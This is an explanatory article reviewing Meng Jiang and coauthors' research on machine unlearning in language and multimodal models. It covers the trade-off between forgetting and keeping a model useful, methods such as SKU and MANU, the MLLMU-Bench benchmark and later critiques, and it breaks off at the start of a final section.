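# Meng Jiang on what machine unlearning can and cannot remove from generative models

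## What it means for a generative model to forget

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most of the early work responded to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right to demand the deletion of their data, and a company that has already trained a model on those data needs some way to comply. Researchers have since applied the idea to generative models, which produce text or images, whereas older models only assigned a category or a number to an input. They now try to remove weapons knowledge, copyrighted novels and painters' styles as well as personal records.

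According to the University of Notre Dame's *Meng Jiang* page, Jiang is a professor of computer science and engineering there and program chair of the ND–IBM Tech Ethics Lab. Most of Jiang's published work on unlearning is in four papers. Zheyuan Liu, also of Notre Dame, is the first author of all four, and Jiang is the last, the place that usually goes to the senior researcher. The broadest is a survey, *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, July 2024). *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) presented Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU), a method for removing harmful knowledge from large language models, the text generators behind chatbots. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) presented a set of test questions about private facts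 for multimodal models, here language models that take images as well as text. The set covers 500 invented people and 153 celebrities, with more than 14 questions and answers for each. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) proposed MANU, a method that removes the neurons most important to the unwanted knowledge from such models.

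A fifth paper, *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025), also has Liu as first author and Jiang as last. Jiang and eight others coauthored a July 2026 conference tutorial in San Diego, *Knowledge Control for Responsible Generative AI* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026), on unlearning, knowledge editing and methods that act while a model is running. The rest of the record consists of papers. The whole record is joint work, so the views in it belong to Jiang and coauthors together.

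### The older problem

Unlearning began with models that classify or predict. A bank, for example, might train a model on customer records and then find that some of them, the forget set, should not have been included. The bank wants the model it would have gotten by training only on the remaining records, the retain set. Deleting the forget set and retraining from scratch is guaranteed to produce that model, but it requires repeating the whole training process.

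In the survey, Liu and colleagues divide unlearning methods into two kinds. Exact unlearning produces a model that performs identically to one retrained without the data. Some exact methods split the data into shards beforehand, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one piece of the system. Approximate unlearning only has to produce a model that performs similarly to the retrained one, which allows for gains in speed and usefulness.

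"Similarly" needs a definition, and the usual one borrows from privacy theory. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a version that Neel and coauthors published in 2021. Training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary from run to run, so two retrainings on the same records give two slightly different models. The comparison is therefore between probabilities. For every set S of possible model weights, both of these must hold:

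P(retrained model falls in S) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model falls in S) + δ

P(unlearned model falls in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model falls in S) + δ

When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. When ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent more likely under one procedure than under the other, so even someone who inspects the weights learns little about which procedure produced them.

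A model can meet this standard and still give the right answer about a deleted record. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the retrained model may get the record right too, because it can generalise from the others. To tell which records a model can predict this way, they use a memorization score that Feldman proposed in 2020. The score is the probability that a model predicts an example correctly after training on it, minus the probability that it does so without having trained on it. A photograph of a cat with the label "chair" scores high, since a model would not predict that label without having seen it. A bank customer with a typical salary in a common job would score close to zero, so the correct response to a request to delete that customer's record is to leave the model almost as it is.

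### From records to outputs

For a language model, that response is much less satisfying. In the survey, Liu and colleagues imagine a model, trained on bank data, that gives a named customer's income in response to some prompt. The prompt may ask directly what that customer earns, or it may be as loose as "tell me the income of someone you know." A customer who wants the figure kept private has reason to worry about both.

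Jiang and coauthors define a generative model's forget set by its outputs. For a classifier, the forget set is a set of input–output pairs from the training data. For a generative model, it is every pair (x, y) in which y is an unwanted output and x is any prompt, which they shorten to the set of unwanted outputs. An unwanted output could be a person's leaked income, a toxic remark or a passage from a copyrighted book.

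This makes forget sets much easier to assemble, because the outputs on the list need not occur in the training data. SKU relied on this. In the SKU paper, Liu and colleagues reasoned that nobody could find a forget set containing all the harmful information a language model had absorbed, and they took theirs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. They also judged both exact and approximate unlearning impractical for large language models, because of the computation required and the volume of training data. Yet they named retraining without the forget set as the ideal baseline. That is hard to reconcile with their choice of forget set, because retraining without the harmful pairs changes nothing if those pairs were never in the training data.

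Triantafillou and colleagues, most of them at Google, address this difficulty by using "untraining" for removing the influence of particular records and "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept, of which the forget set holds only examples. Unlearning is then judged against a model trained without any instance of the behaviour, including those nobody listed. On this view, a user's privacy request calls for untraining, and removing weapons knowledge calls for unlearning. They concede that in practice nobody may be able to specify every instance, and that a very general capability, such as detecting edges in images, may have no natural set to remove.

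The survey's definition is stricter than both of theirs. A model that had never encountered a customer's income might still guess it correctly from the customer's job and address. A comparison with a retrained model would not count this as a failure, but the survey's definition does, because the unwanted output has appeared. Taken literally, the definition also covers a prompt that contains the income and asks the model to repeat it. Almost no competent language model could pass that test, so a usable definition has to exclude prompts that reveal the answer.

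### Three measures

Liu and colleagues turn the new definition into three scores, each between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Let g be the original model and h the unlearned one. F is the set of listed unwanted outputs, U is a set of similar unwanted outputs outside that list, and R is the retain set. I(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Forgetting accuracy = (1/|F|) × Σ I(h(x) ≠ y for every prompt x), summed over the outputs y in F

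Locality = (1/|R|) × Σ I(h(x) = g(x)), summed over the prompts x in R

Generalizability = (1/|U|) × Σ I(h(x) ≠ y for every prompt x), summed over the outputs y in U

Forgetting accuracy is the share of listed outputs that no prompt can make the model produce. The survey's term is simply "accuracy", which elsewhere usually means the share of questions a model answers correctly. Nobody can try every prompt, and an untried one might still produce an output that was counted as forgotten, so a measured score is only an upper limit on the true one.

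Generalizability is the same share for unwanted outputs that played no part in the unlearning. The survey is not quite consistent about which outputs these are. Its formal definitions put the unwanted pairs that occur in the training data in the listed set and all others in the unseen set, but its discussion of the measures separates examples used for unlearning from examples met afterwards. The second reading is the workable one because a forget set need not come from the training data. It also matches the SKU experiments, which tested the models on harmful prompts from the unlearning stage and on new ones.

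Locality is the share of retain-set prompts on which the unlearned model answers as the original did. Jiang and coauthors note that the comparison is with the original model, not with the truth. If the original model named Sydney as the capital of Australia, an unlearned model that answers Canberra has lower locality than one that repeats the mistake. Researchers commonly estimate locality with benchmarks such as the multiple-choice test MMLU, which measure correct answers instead. A model that loses fifty right answers and gains fifty others has the same MMLU score as before but lower locality. In the SKU paper, Liu and colleagues came closer to the definition by using an automatic measure, BLEURT, to score how similar the two models' replies to harmless prompts were.

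Without locality, a model could score perfectly on the other two measures, forgetting accuracy and generalizability, by returning a blank for every prompt. This is the extreme case of a conflict between forgetting and usefulness that recurs throughout Jiang's work on methods.

In a hypothetical case, a bank lists 4 customers' incomes for removal, sets aside 5 other incomes that it does not use during unlearning, and picks 100 ordinary prompts as its retain set. Afterwards, testers find a prompt that still produces 1 of the 4 listed incomes, so forgetting accuracy is 3/4, or 0.75. The model answers 90 of the 100 ordinary prompts as it did before, so locality is 0.9. The testers also extract 2 of the 5 set-aside incomes, so generalizability is 3/5, or 0.6. With numbers this small, the lower score for the set-aside incomes would be only weak evidence that the method had suppressed the listed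 incomes more than the model's general tendency to disclose incomes.

These figures don't show how much the unlearning achieved, because they don't include the original model's score. Liu and colleagues allow for listed outputs that the original model never produced under any prompt. If that was true of two of the four incomes, the original model already had a forgetting accuracy of 0.5, and unlearning added 0.25 to reach 0.75.

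The formulas also check only for exact wording, so a model that stops producing the listed sentence but gives the same income in a paraphrase earns the full point. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a real case, reported by Li and coauthors in 2025. Li's group studied gradient ascent, which reverses training so that the model gets worse at predicting the forget set, and a related method called NPO. The models stopped generating the target text but still generated related text that contained the same knowledge. Researchers therefore usually replace the exact match with a judgement of content. For harmful text, they often have another language model, such as GPT-4, rate the replies. For private data, they may measure how much the model has memorized, or run a membership inference attack, which tries to detect whether a given record was in the training data.

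### Reasons for unlearning

Privacy is the oldest reason the survey lists for unlearning. Besides the European regulation, Liu and colleagues name the California Consumer Privacy Act and Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information. They see a particular risk in models trained on individual users' data, such as medical records, because a generative model can reproduce what it has memorized.

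Harmful content covers toxic or illegal text and, for image generators, nudity and other material that the models learned from huge web datasets. LAION, a common source of training images, has 5.85 billion image–text pairs, too many to check by hand.

Jiang and coauthors consider copyright harder to handle, especially for language models. An image generator's imitation of Van Gogh is a fairly distinct concept to target, but a book is difficult to separate from everything else a language model has learned, and it is unclear what the model should produce in its place. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from a language model by replacing expressions peculiar to the books with generic ones. The survey warns that this approach can make the model less useful and more prone to false statements.

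Another reason for unlearning is bias, because models absorb stereotypes from their training text, which can then do harm in settings such as medical care. The last reason is false answers. Unlearning should only stop a model from giving the wrong answer, so a model that used to give a wrong date for a battle and now declines to answer has met the goal. Supplying the right answer requires model editing, a related technique that replaces one piece of knowledge with another.

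## The trade-off between forgetting and keeping the model useful

Whatever the reason for unlearning, a method has to remove the unwanted knowledge and leave the rest of the model working. Jiang and coauthors think these two aims conflict. Pieced together from their papers, the argument runs as follows:

- A model stores different pieces of knowledge in overlapping sets of weights, a condition they call knowledge entanglement.
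- Changing weights to remove one piece therefore changes other pieces too.
- More thorough removal takes larger changes.
- Stronger forgetting therefore makes the model less useful.

In the survey, Liu and colleagues cite other groups' experiments to support the claim of overlap. Maini and coauthors built TOFU, a test about 200 invented authors, and found that models often lost unrelated information during unlearning. Gandikota and coauthors found that erasing one style from an image generator could alter other styles.

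Neither result shows that the damage has to grow with the forgetting. That depends on how often a change that helps forgetting also harms the knowledge worth keeping. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, tried to reduce this conflict during training. Their method, PRISM, computes two gradients at each step. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises some quantity fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_f be the gradient of the forgetting objective, which training lowers, and g_r the gradient of the model's loss on the retain set, which should not rise. PRISM removes from g_f whatever part lies along g_r:

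corrected g_f = g_f − (g_f · g_r / |g_r|²) × g_r

In a model with only two weights, suppose g_r is (1, 0) and g_f is (−0.6, 0.8). An uncorrected step of size η lowers the forgetting objective by about η and raises the retain-set loss by about 0.6η. With the corrected g_f of (0, 0.8), to a first approximation, the retain-set loss does not change, but the forgetting objective falls by only 0.64η. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the corrected g_f would be zero, and no small step could lower the forgetting objective without raising the retain-set loss.

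Yan and coauthors tested PRISM on a model that had learned the Harry Potter books. The model scored 49.6 for knowledge in the retain set with the correction and 32.6 without it. Both versions scored zero for recall of the forget set. Two models can therefore forget equally well, as far as these tests can measure, and still differ widely in usefulness. The argument from entanglement supports the view that forgetting tends to make a model less useful, but how much usefulness it loses depends on the method.

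### Gradient ascent and its collapse

The price is highest for gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set:

new weights = old weights + λ × (gradient of the loss on the forget set)

Here λ sets the size of each step. The usual loss for a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that word, and it has no upper limit. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.01 adds 3.9 to the loss. Lowering it from 0.01 to one in a million adds another 9.2, although the word was already unlikely. Training has no natural stopping point, so it keeps changing weights that also carry other knowledge. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier,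 where the gradient never shrinks below a fixed size and gradient ascent fails to converge.

When Yan and colleagues applied gradient ascent to the Harry Potter model, its score on the retain set dropped to nearly zero after enough training steps, a result researchers call catastrophic collapse.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and coauthors proposed in 2024, weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Let r be the probability that the unlearned model gives to an unwanted output, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average, over the forget set, of

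(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. This quantity cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it shows that NPO multiplies gradient ascent's push on each example by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, and so is the multiplier. With β at 1, the multiplier is down to about 0.02 by the time the unwanted output has become a hundred times less likely.

Zhang's group proved that a model can approach collapse exponentially more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent, though it may still collapse. Yan and coauthors rated each method by the geometric mean of its forgetting, usefulness and privacy scores, which is zero whenever any of the three is zero. When the forget set was BBC News articles, gradient ascent and plain NPO both scored zero because the models had collapsed and were no longer useful. Plain task vectors also scored zero, because they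 had removed almost nothing. PRISM had the best score of the eight methods, 0.522.

PRISM also made the model more prone to needless refusals. In a separate test on hazardous biological knowledge, the unlearned model refused every prompt in XSTest, which checks for such refusals, while the original had refused 87.8% of them. Yan and coauthors attribute this partly to the NPO component, which at high strength can suppress harmless text close to the forget set. They conclude that mainstream methods "inevitably exhibit trade-offs", or else are unstable or easy to attack. "Inevitably" is too strong, because they compared existing methods and did not prove that a better one is impossible.

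### Eight families of methods

The survey sorts unlearning methods into eight families and marks which of its three measures each family does well on. Liu and colleagues based these marks on their judgement of the literature, not on scores.

| Family | What the developer does | Forgetting accuracy | Locality | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods with reversed loss | Trains the model to predict the forget set worse | ✓ | | ✓ |
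| Gradient methods without reversed loss | Fine-tunes in the ordinary direction on chosen data | | ✓ | |
| Data sharding | Trains on separate pieces of the data and retrains only the affected piece | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Knowledge distillation | Trains a student model to copy a teacher's acceptable behaviour | | ✓ | |
| Extra trainable layers | Freezes the model and trains added layers to forget | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
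| Task vectors | Fine-tunes on unwanted data, then subtracts the change | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Operations on small modules | Does a similar subtraction inside small add-on modules | ✓ | | ✓ |
| In-context unlearning | Leaves the weights alone and changes the prompt or context | ✓ | ✓ | |

Three of the eight families (data sharding, extra trainable layers and in-context unlearning) have marks for both forgetting accuracy and locality, so removing the listed outputs need not damage the rest of the model. Locality and generalizability conflict more sharply, since seven of the eight families have a mark for only one of them. Entanglement would explain this, because a change broad enough to suppress unlisted harmful answers is also more likely to affect harmless ones.

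Extra trainable layers are the only family with all three marks. In Chen and Yang's 2023 version, the developer inserts an unlearning layer into the network and trains only that layer. Each deletion request gets its own layer, and a formula then merges the layers into one. According to the survey, this approach may need a lot of computation, and a related design, which adds simple layers on top of a pretrained model, may leave the model less useful than full fine-tuning would. Because the original weights stay frozen, they still hold the knowledge that the added layers suppress.

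### Subtracting harmful knowledge

SKU, the method Jiang and coauthors published in 2024, is based on task vectors, which Ilharco and coauthors introduced in 2022. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on unwanted text to make it better at producing that text, then records how much each weight changed. These changes make up the task vector, and subtracting them from the original weights should make the model worse at producing the text. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 2.0 to 2.3, its entry in the task vector is 0.3, and the weight in the unlearned model is 1.7.

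In the SKU paper, Liu and colleagues argued that fine-tuning on harmful answers alone misses too much, so they trained the copy on three objectives at once. One is to learn the harmful answer to each harmful prompt. Another is to learn mismatched answers, which are harmful replies taken at random from other prompts, so a question about making a weapon might be paired with advice on fraud. The mismatched answers are meant to capture a wider range of harmful content than the specific question-and-answer pairs in the forget set.

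The remaining objective trains the copy to answer normal prompts differently from the original model. Jiang and coauthors reason that the later subtraction reverses this drift and so protects ordinary answers. This is doubtful because the original model never had the drift, so subtracting it moves the model away from its ordinary answers in the opposite direction, by about the same distance when the changes are small. As written, the paper's formulas have the opposite sign and keep the copy close to the original on normal prompts, which would better explain the results. Without this objective, perplexity on normal prompts was 30.45 instead of 24.86.

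That figure comes from LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model and one of three they tested. The model's other results are below. GPT-4 judged which answers were harmful, and BLEURT measured how closely answers to normal prompts resembled the original model's.

| Method | Harmful answers, prompts from unlearning | Harmful answers, new prompts | Perplexity, normal prompts | BLEURT, normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
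| Original model | 57% | 55% | 19.84 | 0.850 |
| Plain fine-tuning on harmless data | 52% | 51% | 15.78 | −0.852 |
| Plain task vector | 35% | 39% | 72.22 | −1.341 |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | above 1,000 | −2.115 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers | 3.5% | 5% | above 1,000 | −1.995 |
| SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.86 | −1.211 |

Gradient ascent produced the fewest harmful answers, but its perplexity above 1,000 suggests that it also produced few coherent ones. SKU came close to gradient ascent's harmful rates and kept the text readable. Nearly half of SKU's reduction in harmful answers came from the mismatched answers. Without them, its harmful rate was 28.5%, while perplexity and BLEURT on normal prompts improved slightly, to 22.94 and −1.147. SKU therefore also involves a trade-off, but the mismatched answers greatly increased forgetting with only a small loss of usefulness.

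### Whether SKU resolved the trade-off

Jiang and coauthors concluded that SKU "effectively resolves the trade-off between unlearning and utility". Their table shows that SKU worsened perplexity on LLaMA2-7B by about a quarter, from 19.84 to 24.86, though they described the result as better than the original model's. Perplexity did improve on OPT-2.7B, the smallest of the three models, from 31.51 to 25.46.

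The BLEURT scores look worse but are harder to interpret. The original model's 0.850 presumably comes from comparing its answers with themselves, which would put it near the maximum. Plain fine-tuning lowered the score to −0.852 while removing almost no harmful behaviour, so a large part of SKU's fall to −1.211 may come from changes in wording that any further training would cause. Different wording doesn't necessarily make an answer worse, but it does count against locality.

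The claim that SKU is the best method is based on average ranks. On LLaMA2-7B, SKU came second for both forgetting and usefulness, for an average of 2. Gradient ascent came first for forgetting and last for usefulness, and plain fine-tuning did the reverse, so each averaged 3. Ranks ignore how far apart the methods are, but the underlying scores also support the claim, since no other method in the table matched SKU on both harmful answers and perplexity. The authors concede that SKU is not the best on every measure. Their ideal is a harmful rate of 0% with the usefulness of a fine-tuned model, and SKU fell short of both.

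SKU seems to have greatly reduced how much usefulness a model loses when it forgets, but not to have eliminated the loss. The group's survey, published later in 2024, fits that reading better than the SKU paper's conclusion does. The survey describes the trade-off as a significant remaining challenge, gives the task-vector family no mark for locality, and notes that nobody had verified SKU on targets other than harmful knowledge.

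The group ran such a test the next year, in a paper by Liu and colleagues on separating bias from reasoning. They ran SKU on Mistral-7B with a forget set of biased answers to questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. SKU raised accuracy on BBQ from 44.33% to 76.96% but lowered average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks from 52.61% to 48.76%. Plain fine-tuning on fair answers did better on both, scoring 83.35% on BBQ and 50.53% on the reasoning benchmarks.

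Unlike in the SKU experiments, the training data here contained a fair answer to each biased question, which gave fine-tuning an advantage. When developers know how the model should answer, teaching it that answer may work better than subtracting the wrong one.

The new method in the same paper, Selective Disentanglement Unlearning (SDU), is designed to change fewer weights. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on biased answers and marks the weights with the largest gradients. After fine-tuning on fair answers, it calculates a correction and applies it only to the marked weights. SDU scored 90.94% on BBQ and 50.93% on reasoning, the best balance in the comparison, though its reasoning score was still 1.68 points below the original model's. The paper highlights a 62.6% improvement in reasoning, but that is relative to gradient ascent, which had severely damaged the model, and the gain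 over plain fine-tuning was 0.4 points.

### Copyrighted books

Entanglement is hardest to avoid with copyrighted books. With private facts and harmful text, the survey notes, a developer can at least identify the samples to remove. But a language model may have learned the content of a famous novel from reviews, summaries and quotations as well as from the book itself, and the novel's passages share vocabulary and ideas with many other texts. Liu and colleagues say their warning about word replacement also applies to training the model to give random replies.

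In the Harry Potter experiments by Yan and colleagues, unlearning methods differed widely in how much they damaged the model, and more damage did not always mean more forgetting. A version of NPO that also trains on the retain set reduced recall of the forget set to zero and scored 30.3 on the retain set, compared with 49.6 for PRISM. RMU, which pushes the model's internal representation of the forget set in a random direction, scored only 14.9 on the retain set and still recalled some facts from the books.

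### Repeated requests

So far each experiment has involved one round of unlearning. A company handling deletion requests would have to unlearn repeatedly, each time starting from a model that earlier requests had already altered. The survey singled out task vectors as risky in this setting, citing a 2024 study by Dou and coauthors, who found that repeatedly subtracting them could badly degrade a model.

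Wuerkaixi and colleagues identified two causes of the extra damage. The first is that every round of unlearning makes the model somewhat less useful, and these losses add up. The second arises when requests are similar, because unlearning one user's data also partly erases the next user's. A method that then applies its full strength to the partly forgotten text overshoots. Task vectors do this because the size of the gradient in fine-tuning is proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives a word. If earlier rounds have reduced p from 0.5 to 0.01, 1/p rises from 2 to 100, and fine-tuning moves the weights much further than it needs to.

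They checked this by having a model unlearn five parts of TOFU one after another with a variant of NPO. The model gave later parts a lower probability before it had unlearned them. It also lost more usefulness than when it unlearned each part separately from the original weights, though it forgot a similar amount.

Their remedy, ALKN, keeps the task vector but softens the training target for text that the model has partly forgotten. It also steers different requests towards different weights. In their experiments, it retained over 95% of the model's usefulness, while some competing methods lost all of it. The survey's warning therefore applies more narrowly, because the instability seems to come from repeating the same full-strength subtraction, not from subtraction itself.

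A longer test gave worse results, including for one of Jiang's own methods. In *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained two multimodal models on invented medical reports and labour contracts, then made 100 deletion requests in a row, each covering seven people, to remove 700 of the 1,000 people in the data. After a single request, gradient ascent lowered one model's score on general questions about images from 76.8% to 24.3%. NPO barely affected that model, Qwen2-VL, at first, but by the tenth request it produced no valid results on either model because training had become unstable or the model had collapsed.

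MANU, the neuron-removal method from Jiang's group, preserved general accuracy for longer. On Qwen2-VL, accuracy was 67.9% after one request and 64.4% after 20, but only 10.3% after 50. Its forgetting was not selective either. After ten requests, the model answered 71.9% of image questions about the people it was supposed to forget and 71.5% about those it was supposed to remember. After 50, the figures were 23.9% and 25.5%.

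MMUnlearner, a method from another group, preserved Qwen2-VL much better, with 68.0% general accuracy after all 100 requests. On the other model, LLaVA, general accuracy ended at 12.1%. MMUnlearner also had the largest rebound of the methods that Wang and colleagues could follow to the end. Accuracy on previously deleted records rose by an average of 5.45 points between consecutive checkpoints, with falls counted as zero.

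## Whether the knowledge is gone, and how one could tell

A developer who reports successful unlearning could mean that the model has stopped producing the unwanted output, or that its weights no longer contain the underlying knowledge. If only the output has stopped, someone might recover the knowledge by altering or retraining the model. When accuracy on deleted records rises again, as it did with MMUnlearner, the model may never have lost them.

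Forgetting accuracy, the survey's main measure of removal, depends only on outputs. Suppose the bank from the earlier example leaves its model untouched and adds a filter that blocks every reply containing one of the four listed incomes. If the filter never misses, no prompt can produce a listed income, so forgetting accuracy is 1. Locality is also 1 if none of the ordinary answers contain those figures. But anyone who copied the unchanged weights could run the model without the filter and ask for the incomes.

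In-context unlearning works much like such a filter. In a version by Pawelczyk and coauthors, the developer puts examples before the user's question. Some are harmless questions with correct answers, and one is the targeted question with a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues note in the survey that this approach leaves the knowledge in the weights. They credit it with accuracy in forgetting and with locality, but not with generalizability. A filter that recognised only the listed outputs would get the same ratings.

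Real prompts fall well short of a perfect filter. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues tested two prompt-based methods in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), using TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on 20 questions and answers about each author, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The usual score, forget quality, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a statistical test cannot distinguish the model's behaviour on those authors from that of a model that never saw them. Pawelczyk's method scored 0.405 for two authors and 0.006 for twenty. NPO, which changes the model's weights, scored above 0.9 throughout.

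### Private facts in pictures and text

MLLMU-Bench tests models that can recall a private fact from a photograph as well as from a name. Each of its 500 invented people has a computer-generated portrait and a profile written by GPT-4o, with details such as birthplace, salary and medical conditions. The benchmark also includes 153 celebrities as a control, since forgetting an invented person should not affect what the model knows about a real one. Half of the 20,754 questions include an image, and the rest are text only. The questions are multiple-choice, open-ended or fill-in-the-blank.

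Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, on the profiles and then had them unlearn 5, 10 or 15% of the invented people. They compared four training methods against simply instructing the model not to generate personal information. Two of the methods were gradient ascent and NPO. The others were gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set, and KL minimization, which keeps the model's predictions about retained people close to the original model's. The results below are for LLaVA with 25 people to forget. The last row comes from the group's later paper on MANU.

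| Method | People to forget, multiple choice | People to remember, multiple choice | Celebrities, multiple choice | People to forget, fill in the blank | People to remember, fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 51.7% | 46.1% | 51.8% | 25.8% | 27.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.4% | 39.1% | 45.6% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Gradient difference | 43.6% | 41.1% | 46.5% | 16.0% | 16.9% |
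| KL minimization | 46.8% | 38.8% | 45.6% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| NPO | 45.6% | 42.6% | 49.5% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 46.8% | 43.0% | 51.6% | 23.8% | 26.8% |
| MANU | 41.3% | 43.4% | 49.6% | 17.1% | 24.1% |

Gradient ascent lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 7.3 points for the people the model was supposed to forget and by 7.0 points for those it was supposed to remember. KL minimization lowered accuracy more for the people to remember than for those to forget. No method came close to erasing the fill-in answers, which are hard to guess. The multiple-choice scores are harder to interpret because some correct answers must be lucky guesses. The main results don't include a model that had never seen the profiles, so they don't show how many were guesses.

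The benchmark tests whether unlearning generalizes by using portraits in new poses and reworded questions. NPO lowered multiple-choice accuracy by only 3.4 points on these, compared with 6.1 points on the original questions.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The benchmark has no group photographs, which would test whether a model can forget one person and still recognise the others. It tests the removal of everything about a person, though a real request might concern only an address. The researchers also taught the models these profiles just before removing them. Such recent, isolated facts may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data.

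### Forgetting the face but not the name

In imbalanced unlearning, a model might withhold a person's salary when the question comes with a portrait but give it when the question contains only a name. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, suggest that the two kinds of question activate partly different neurons. If so, training a model to withhold the fact for one kind of question can leave it able to answer the other.

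Their remedy, MANU, runs the model on the forget set and the retain set, with and without images, and records how strongly each neuron responds. From these records it calculates the neuron's importance to each set, and then a score:

score = importance to forget set / (importance to retain set + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The developer sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

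Importance is the sum of four measures. Three of them compare the neuron's activity on the two kinds of input, and the simplest of these is

|A_image − A_text| / (A_image + A_text + ε)

where A_image and A_text are the neuron's average activity with and without images. If a neuron averages 3 with images and 1 without on the forget set, this measure is 0.5. If it averages 2.2 and 1.8 on the retain set, the measure is 0.1. On this measure alone the neuron would score 5, which makes it a strong candidate for removal. But a neuron that responded equally to a person's portrait and name would get zero, although it might carry the knowledge that both routes use. Only the remaining measure, based on how much a neuron's activity varies, could pick it out.

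On MLLMU-Bench, MANU was the most selective method in the table. It lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 10.5 points for people the model was meant to forget and by 2.7 points for people it was meant to remember. Those figures average over questions with and without images. Liu and colleagues show the two kinds of question separately only in charts, where gradient ascent and gradient difference lowered accuracy more on questions with images, while MANU's reductions were more similar across the two.

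With 50 people to forget, raising the share of neurons removed from 2% to 10% lowered the model's accuracy on those people by another 3.6 points, but lowered its accuracy on the people whose information it was supposed to keep by 10.7 points. The group calls MANU a preliminary study and says that its resistance to attacks needs further testing.

### Real people and places

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that benchmarks such as MLLMU-Bench can make unlearning look easier than it is. They had models unlearn real faces and landmarks learned in pretraining, and comparable invented ones learned in fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, accuracy on the invented ones dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly.

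They also prove, under certain assumptions, that removing pretrained knowledge must do some damage. A developer can undo fine-tuning at no cost by restoring the earlier weights, but has no earlier copy that lacks just one pretrained fact. Let γ be the required drop in the model's score on the unwanted knowledge, and K the most that this score can change per unit of movement in the weights. The weights then have to move a distance of at least γ/K. Suppose that moving a distance d costs at least μd²/2 in retained knowledge, less a possible gain of at most ε₀d. When γ is large enough for the cost to outweigh the gain, the loss is at least

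μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

With K = 1, μ = 2 and ε₀ = 0.1, a drop of 0.4 causes damage of at least 0.12, and a drop of 0.8 causes damage of at least 0.56. This would explain why damage has to grow with forgetting, which the argument from entanglement did not. But the penalty μd²/2 applies to movement in every direction, so the proof assumes from the start that no sizeable change to the weights is harmless. Chew and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption.

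They also object that researchers often test unlearning on the same examples they used to train it. MLLMU-Bench only partly avoids this, because it has altered portraits and questions for the people the model should forget but not for those it should remember. Comparing methods at the same settings can also mislead. RMU clearly beat KL minimization at one learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, but lost to it at a rate five times higher.

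Chew and colleagues built a benchmark, GEMMU, from 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They tuned each of nine methods separately and tested them on unseen images. MANU came sixth on LLaVA-1.5-7B and fifth on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Gradient difference, which MANU had beaten on MLLMU-Bench, came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen.

GEMMU also measures the imbalance between forgetting with images and without them. On LLaVA, MANU lowered scores on the forget set by 39.6% with images and 24.9% without. On Qwen3-VL the reductions were 50.5% and 56.8%. Plain gradient ascent was about as even, with reductions of 34.4% and 43.9% on LLaVA and 50.3% and 49.6% on Qwen3-VL. RMU was by far the most uneven. On Qwen3-VL it cut scores by 96.2% with images and 1.9% without, so it removed the model's ability to recognise the things in the pictures but left nearly all the information about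 them in place. Imbalanced unlearning is therefore a real problem, but MANU did not consistently prevent it, and gradient ascent did not always cause it.

The GEMMU ranking also has a weakness, because it rewards methods for scoring below chance on the forget set. It subtracts a method's average score on that set from its average on the retain set. After unlearning with gradient difference, LLaVA scored 0% on the text-only multiple-choice questions about forgotten things, whereas a model that had never learned about them would get some right by guessing. This score means LLaVA either gave unusable answers or had learned to avoid the correct ones, which it could do reliably only if it still recognised them.

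### Proving that no prompt works

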